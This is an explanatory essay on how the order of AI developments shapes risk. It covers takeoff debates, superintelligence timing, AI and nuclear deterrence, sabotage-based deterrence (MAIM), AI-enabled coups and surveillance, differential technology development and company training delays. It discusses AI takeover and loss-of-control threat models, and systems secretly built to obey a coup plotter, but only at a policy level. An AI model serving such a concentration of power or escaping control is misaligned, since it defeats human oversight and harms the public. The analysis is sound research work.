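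Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one, which should be nearly as useful. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly than technological ability did between chimpanzees and humans, whose similar brains led to hugely different results. This was because AI companies try to make their systems useful, while evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to build technology.

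Yudkowsky answered point by point in 2021. He accepted that slightly worse systems would come first but denied that they would matter nearly as much. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, and that changed nothing. Slow institutions can also limit the effect of an improvement, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters if approval takes months. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could master many new fields at once. AI developers might stumble on a similar leap, and AI that redesigned itself could leap further. He expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

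So far, economic growth has matched Yudkowsky's expectations better than Christiano's. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but world output is still growing at about its usual pace. Yudkowsky also gave a higher probability than Christiano did that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Christiano's view fits better with the enormous investment before AGI and the fairly steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

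Neither record settles the main disagreement, which is about what happens once AI does most AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. World output is also a poor measure of strategic change, because a single advance, such as one in code-breaking, can shift power while adding almost nothing to output. AI could therefore upset the balance of power early even if Yudkowsky is right about the economy.

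### Why the order changes the total risk

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked whether superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology should come first if both are coming anyway. Advanced nanotechnology would build things atom by atom and could produce terrible weapons. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help people control nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive it and then face the risk from superintelligence as well.

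The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines the two kinds of risk that the argument combines. A *state risk* lasts as long as a condition does, so it adds up over time. For example, the longer people go without a defence against asteroids, the more likely they are to be hit by one. A *step risk* comes from a transition, and the speed of the transition doesn't necessarily change it.

The table uses invented probabilities of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If superintelligence goes well, it removes the yearly risk.

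| What happens | Yearly risk until superintelligence | One-off risk from superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes at once | None | 20% | 20% |
| A dangerous technology comes now, superintelligence in 20 years | 1% | 20% | 35% |
| The same, but preparation halves the one-off risk | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| No dangerous technology comes, and people prepare for 20 years | 0.1% | 10% | 12% |
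| Better forecasting and negotiation come now, superintelligence in five years | 0.2% | 12% | 13% |

In the second row, people have an 82% chance of surviving the 20 years and then an 80% chance of surviving superintelligence, so they have a 65% chance of surviving both.

In 2003 Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care. The first two rows support this. But he later put more weight on preparation, which could make superintelligence much safer. Waiting then looks better as long as the yearly risk stays low, as in the fourth row. The last row shows what Forethought hopes for. Bostrom's argument assumes that the earlier technology doesn't make superintelligence safer. That seems right for nanotechnology, but it may be wrong for tools that help people foresee dangers and reach agreements.

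*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* works out how long to wait when the yearly risk is constant and the one-off risk keeps falling. People should wait until another year of preparation would help less than another year of exposure would hurt. Suppose the one-off risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each year. The best wait is about eight years if the yearly risk is 1%, and roughly 30 years if it is 0.1%. So a dangerous technology that arrives early threatens people directly and also gives them a reason to build superintelligence before they have made it as safe as they could.

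The answer also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now and counts ordinary death as a risk of waiting. These people have about 40 years left on average, but might have about 1,400 if superintelligence stopped ageing. On those numbers, building it at once raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay of a few decades would affect them little.

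Bostrom's limit depends on what weaker AI does first. If it had already stopped human ageing, people alive now would have little to gain from the gamble on superintelligence. That order looks unlikely, because treatments for ageing will probably be among the last medical benefits of weaker AI.

### Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

A state has a *secure second strike* if it could survive a surprise nuclear attack with enough weapons left to do unbearable damage to the attacker. If both rivals have one, neither gains by striking first. The weapons most likely to survive are missiles on submarines, which hide in the ocean, and missiles on trucks, which keep moving. Bostrom thought superintelligence could probably develop weapons that safely disarm a nuclear power. A more urgent worry is that weaker AI might make a first strike look possible.

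AI could combine sonar recordings, satellite images and intercepted signals to find hidden launchers. Suppose a state keeps five submarines at sea, and an attacker has to destroy all five at about the same time. If the attacker has an independent 50% chance of destroying each one, it destroys all five 3% of the time. With a 90% chance against each, that rises to 59%, and with a 99% chance, to 95%. Moderately good detection is therefore almost useless for a disarming strike, but further improvements greatly raise the chance of success. These figures understate the danger of a single breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once, because the attacker's successes would no longer be independent.

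Missile defence adds to the danger. If a state launches 400 warheads at a defence that stops 90% of them, 40 get through, enough to destroy dozens of cities. If a first strike has already destroyed 360 of the 400, the same defence lets only four through. A rival may therefore see even a purely defensive system as preparation for an attack.

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Many specialists doubt that AI could complete this process soon. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so even an AI that analysed sensor data perfectly would need far more underwater sensors to find submarines, and navies take years to build and install them. A truck carrying a missile at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after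 a satellite last detected it, which is about how long a long-range missile takes to arrive. The defender can also use AI to place decoys and fool sensors. America's main defence against long-range missiles has had 44 interceptors for years, while Russia has more than a thousand warheads on long-range weapons. No leader could rehearse a disarming strike, and a single missed submarine could destroy many cities.

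These are good reasons to think that second strikes will remain secure for some time, but they are less reassuring about how governments will behave. A new class of submarine takes a decade or more to design and build, so a government has to respond to the weapons it expects its rivals to have. Negele and colleagues argue that the superpowers are already treating AI as a strategic priority because they expect shifts in power.

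A frightened government also has faster options than building submarines. It could plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. It could let more commanders launch without approval. Or it could attack the rival's AI project while its own weapons still deterred retaliation. So AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never helps anyone find a submarine.

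### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage as a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can threaten its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Both outcomes give rivals a reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage alone might persuade the state not to try.

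The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. MAIM can therefore work even if nobody finds out who the saboteur was. The targets are exposed because the largest data centres are so big and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and many AI companies have weak security. States would agree on increasingly severe steps and on which activities are unacceptable, above all fully autonomous AI research. They might later accept inspections.

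Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage worked 70% of the time, a state that carried on would still have a 30% chance of building superintelligence, but it would have no chance if it stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can aim their threats at the riskiest methods, so a state that complies can keep building AI in safer ways. This makes compliance more attractive, but only if the state trusts its rivals not to use the forbidden methods in secret.

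In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz doubts that the threat would be credible. Each side would have to believe that superintelligence is near, that its rival believes this too, and that the rival would risk a war over it. States have seldom struck first in such situations, and North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Sabotage might also gain only a few months. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, and that the uncertainty will cause miscalculation.

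Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but it doesn't follow that threats of sabotage make the race safer, especially if a government mistakes an ordinary training run for a forbidden one.

That mistake would be easy to make, because AI has taken over AI research gradually and there may be no single day when the research becomes fully autonomous. Foreign spies might learn more about a company's progress than the public does, but they would still have to interpret what they learned. MAIM would also work differently on Forethought's three paths. If AI had few visible effects before an explosion, rivals might not prepare their threats in time. If better tools for judgement came first, governments might find it easier to agree on inspections and to recognise a false alarm.

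### Seizing power with fewer people

Weaker AI could also change who holds power inside a country. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *Liberty by Design* warns that automation removes this check on rulers. Employees can refuse unethical work or alert the public, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians, but a fully automated institution has no employees or soldiers to object.

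Suppose a coup needs the help of 200 officers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 87%. If machines replace all but five of them, the chance falls to 5%. Real officers watch what others do, so they don't act independently, but a coup that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail. The plotter could be a president with legal control of automated forces, or an engineer who has secretly built a system to obey someone else. A coup with robot soldiers would not need superintelligence, though *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the great challenges ahead.

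Robot soldiers will probably come later than automated surveillance, because factories have to build them and they have to work reliably. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, and even more informants, to watch 16 million people. If each of them wrote or received 3,000 tokens of text a day, Claude Fable 5.2 could read it all for under $400,000 a day at its public price. An open-weight model would probably cost less, and its developer couldn't cut the government off. A ruler could then find and dismiss disloyal officers, which would make a human army more obedient years before robots could replace it.

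AI could also make a coup harder. Engineers could build military systems that refuse illegal orders or need approval from several institutions. A commenter on Vaintrob's post argued that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising a good proposal, which favours people watching for a plot. That advantage shrinks if plotters can hide what they are doing or disguise its purpose.

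Other states might instead become too weak. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that the main danger from AI is that rapid economic change will destabilise societies, and perhaps make states collapse, before superintelligence exists and while people still need those states to manage it. The article imagines 5,000 years of economic history happening in a couple of months. That seems far too fast, since Binder estimates that even a fully automated economy would take about a year to double. But institutions can fail under much slower change. A court that can hear 10,000 cases a year would fall far behind if AI helped people file 100,000.

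## Can the order be changed on purpose?

Governments and companies may be able to develop some protective technologies before the dangers they guard against appear, even though they can't choose when every technology arrives. Trying to do this is called *differential technology development*.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive because he thought bans would leak. Many independent countries can develop a technology, and some of them will want the money it brings. A leaky ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is good enough, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Since people can still affect how fast each technology arrives, Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, for example, he wanted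 vaccines, protective gear and sensors to come before new weapons.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put more emphasis on existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, shifted the focus from single technologies to how they affect each other. One of them, Anders Sandberg, states the principle in *Differential Technology Development*: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, as locks on nuclear weapons do. It can also limit the harm, as seat belts do, or replace the dangerous technology, as solar panels replace coal.

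This is different from slowing all technology. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in ten years and the protection against it in 12.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years |
| Slow both to half speed | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 years |
| Delay only the danger by 3 years | Year 13 | Year 12 | None |
| Speed up only the protection by 3 years | Year 10 | Year 9 | None |

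Slowing everything doubles the gap, although it also gives governments ten more years to prepare in other ways.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, popularised a related idea in November 2023 under the name *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because Buterin prefers protection that doesn't give a central authority more power, such as clean indoor air and secure open-source software. That preference rules out mass surveillance, though Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting.

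### Has anyone done it before?

Sandberg reviewed past attempts to stop technologies and found that no ban was completely effective. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it, and one authority could decide. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as with the encryption software that the US government tried to contain in the 1990s.

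Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if some determined people get around it. Public opposition also seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Training a frontier AI model takes huge data centres that governments can find, but demand for AI is enormous, and anyone can copy an open-weight model once it is released. Limits on training therefore look easier to enforce than limits on use.

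People have also sped technologies up. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by 89%. Early buyers, often with subsidies, made panels cheaper for later buyers. Early orders for air filters and germ-killing lamps might lower their prices in the same way.

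The best precedent is probably post-quantum encryption. The US standards agency NIST began looking for new methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024, when no quantum computer could break ordinary encryption. When AI later found weaknesses in current methods, a replacement was ready, although nobody had planned for that threat. The early start brought forward the invention of the new methods much more than their use, since US agencies have until 2035 to finish switching.

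### From a lever to an earlier tool

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, applies the idea to AI. They want to speed up tools that help people foresee dangers, reach agreements or counter particular threats. They propose working on data, giving existing models extra training and building software around them, preparing people to adopt the tools, and influencing who gets computing power.

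Outbreak detection shows how these levers work. Suppose that in January 2028 a general AI model becomes able to recognise an unfamiliar virus in sewage. If nobody has prepared, engineers spend a year collecting samples to test it on, then six months building software around it, then a year persuading health agencies to use it, so detection starts in July 2030. If people do all of this beforehand, detection could start in February 2028, more than two years earlier, with the same model.

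The data work would include storing genetic sequences from sewage alongside records of who later fell ill. Researchers could then hide artificial outbreaks in real data and see whether a model finds them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect good tests to speed up development, because developers can train models against them automatically. The test would have to count false alarms too. If 200 sites each send one sample a day and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000 samples, the agency gets about 73 false alarms a year and will soon ignore the system's alarms.

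Software around the model could order a second test before alerting anyone. If the second test is wrong as often as the first, and for unrelated reasons, there would be about one false alarm every 14 years. A later model may make this software obsolete, but it could still be worth building if it works during a dangerous period.

Readiness to adopt depends mostly on institutions. Somebody has to decide who receives an alarm, what evidence justifies closing an airport, and who pays for the sampling. In this example, those decisions take a year, as long as collecting the data, and no advance in AI would make them for the agency.

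Computing power matters more for automated safety research, in which AI would look for ways to keep stronger AI under control. AI companies decide how many chips this work gets. In July 2023, OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received close to that share. Promises like this do little to change the order if outsiders can't check whether they are kept.

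Another worry in safety research is that useful tools will speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some tools, such as automated negotiators, have little to do with building better models. They might attract investment to AI, but they would also draw talented people away from core AI development, so the net effect is probably small. The appendices acknowledge that automating one kind of research could help automate another, and recommend weighing that risk against the benefit of having the tool early.

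This answer is good for negotiation and outbreak detection but weaker for safety research, because an agent that can run safety experiments can run most other AI experiments too. The case for speeding up safety research therefore depends on reserving chips and models for it, which again relies on promises that nobody can check.

### Would the tools have come anyway?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine making an important tool arrive decades sooner. They expect deliberate effort to speed up the most profitable tools by only weeks or a few months. Tools with few buyers might arrive many months or even years sooner.

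They argue that small gains can still matter, because a protective tool might then arrive before the danger instead of after it. The chance of this depends on how fast events move. Suppose a danger is equally likely to appear at any time in the next ten years. Getting the protection three months earlier changes which comes first only if the danger would have appeared in those three months, a 2.5% chance. If the same progress takes two years, a three-month gain has a 12.5% chance of changing the order. So small gains are worth more during an intelligence explosion, provided people can install the tool in time.

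Outside funding could also displace money that companies would have spent themselves. Forethought suggests choosing tools that the market neglects, and work that AI won't soon do cheaply, such as experiments that have to wait for slow biological processes. A grant for one more general AI forecaster, for example, would probably have changed little, because AI roughly caught up with professional forecasters in 2026 and several companies were selling AI forecasts. Outbreak detection is a better candidate, because most of the people it protects would never pay for it.

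So far, public programmes have been small by the standards of AI companies:

- *Software repair.* The US military's DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and fix security flaws. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real ones.
- *Safety research.* In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on *alignment*, or making AI systems do what people intend.
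- *Reasoning.* The Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit, offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000 each for about 12 weeks of work in 2025 on AI tools for human reasoning.

The whole DARPA prize fund is about the same as what Google agreed to pay SpaceX for one day's use of chips. The lead it produced was fairly short, because by April 2026 Anthropic's general-purpose model Mythos could also find serious flaws. The prize changed the order only where maintainers used the winning systems before then.

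Early access for defenders costs less and is easier to link to a result. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain critical software, almost three months before it released a public version with safeguards. At the patching pace in Verizon's 2024 report, that is long enough for organisations to repair more than half of the critical flaws that already had a patch at the start. But a small hospital benefits only if one of the chosen organisations makes or checks its software.

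### Can people tell which technologies protect?

Nielsen's main objection is that people disagree about what counts as defensive, even though each often thinks the answer is obvious. A missile shield can make a first strike more tempting. A vaccine protects people, but a state that reserves it for its own side could use the disease as a weapon. Some people see brain-computer implants as a way to keep up with AI, while others see them as a way for companies to control minds. Bostrom's 2002 paper favoured getting superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now count that as protective.

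The same problem arises with AI tools. Forethought acknowledges that better coordination could help a small clique hold power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help an extortionist. An attacker could even test virus designs on the outbreak detector until one went unnoticed. The operators could prevent much of this by keeping the model on their own computers and accepting only real samples from approved sites. So it makes more sense to judge a particular design and who controls it than to label a whole technology as defensive.

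Work on a protective technology can also lead to a dangerous one. *Superintelligence* discusses this for brain emulation, in which a computer would copy a particular human brain in detail. Such a copy might be safer than an AI with alien goals. But researchers who learned enough to make one might first learn enough to build a machine that uses some of the brain's methods without sharing human values. People who fund a safer technology therefore have to consider what else the research could make possible.

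Some forecasts of a technology's effects have been badly wrong. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim said the machine gun, which he invented, would make war impossible. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when it improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly. Outbreak detection meets these conditions fairly well, but general-purpose AI is harder to predict because it spreads quickly and has so many uses.

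Sandberg also sees an advantage in having many funders, because a good project needs only one of them. If ten funders each have an independent 30% chance of recognising a good tool, the chance that at least one funds it is 97%. But if each also has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful tool for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 65%. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt present the freedom to act alone as a reason to speed things up rather than slow them down. That freedom is useful for tools whose harm would be limited, but funders should compare their judgements before funding anything that could cause a catastrophe.

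### Do company delays change the order?

A company can also slow its own work. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects.

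The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because research continues during the delay. If the new model would have made research 5% faster, getting it six weeks later sets research back by about two days, and the training run can use whatever the researchers learned while they waited.

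Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when somebody first builds a dangerous system.

The waiting period could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggests that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The paper used the AI Futures Project's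 own model, so its result does not independently support the project's estimates.

Delaying all AI doesn't by itself change the order of its effects, because it also delays the many protective tools that need the same models. It does give people more time for protections that don't depend on better AI, such as replacing old encryption or installing air filters, though a few extra days is very little time for either.

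The other two measures are closer to differential development. The 14-day rule covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic could use a new model for safety work first. If it finished a new frontier model every 60 days, safety researchers could have the newest one to themselves for almost a quarter of the time. Moving 100 people to alignment for six weeks provides about 12 person-years of work. That work may change the order more than the two or three days do, if it produces methods that the next model needs.

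Longer delays would require other companies and countries to agree. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks a deal with China. Nobody has shown how long safety research would take, but if many years are necessary, Lifland is right that no American company or law could provide them alone.

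Support for having the option to slow AI development has grown inside the companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for doing so if it becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden".

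### How could a programme show that it worked?

Counting the tools a funder paid for doesn't show whether they came sooner than they otherwise would have. A lottery could help answer this for outbreak detection. Suppose 40 regions ask for help preparing, but the programme can fund only 20, so it picks them at random. When a suitable AI model appears, all 40 can use it. Testers then put a harmless genetic marker into each region's sewage every month and record when the region first detects it reliably.

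If the prepared regions take two months and the others take 20, the programme brought detection forward by 18 months. If both groups take two months, the programme paid for something that would have happened without it.

To find out whether the order changed, researchers would also need to know when the danger began. They could keep repeating the laboratory trials that measure how much AI helps novices with biology. If AI began to give novices substantial practical help in the tenth month, the prepared regions would already have had a working detector for eight months, while the others would not get one for another ten.

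A lottery is harder to arrange for safety research, because the results of the research reach everyone. Before announcing the money, a funder could instead ask independent forecasters when they expect a method to be in use with the programme and without it. This is weaker evidence, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme. Anthropic could provide more direct evidence by publishing what its safety researchers did with each new model during the 14 days, and whether any of that work changed how the company trained the next one.
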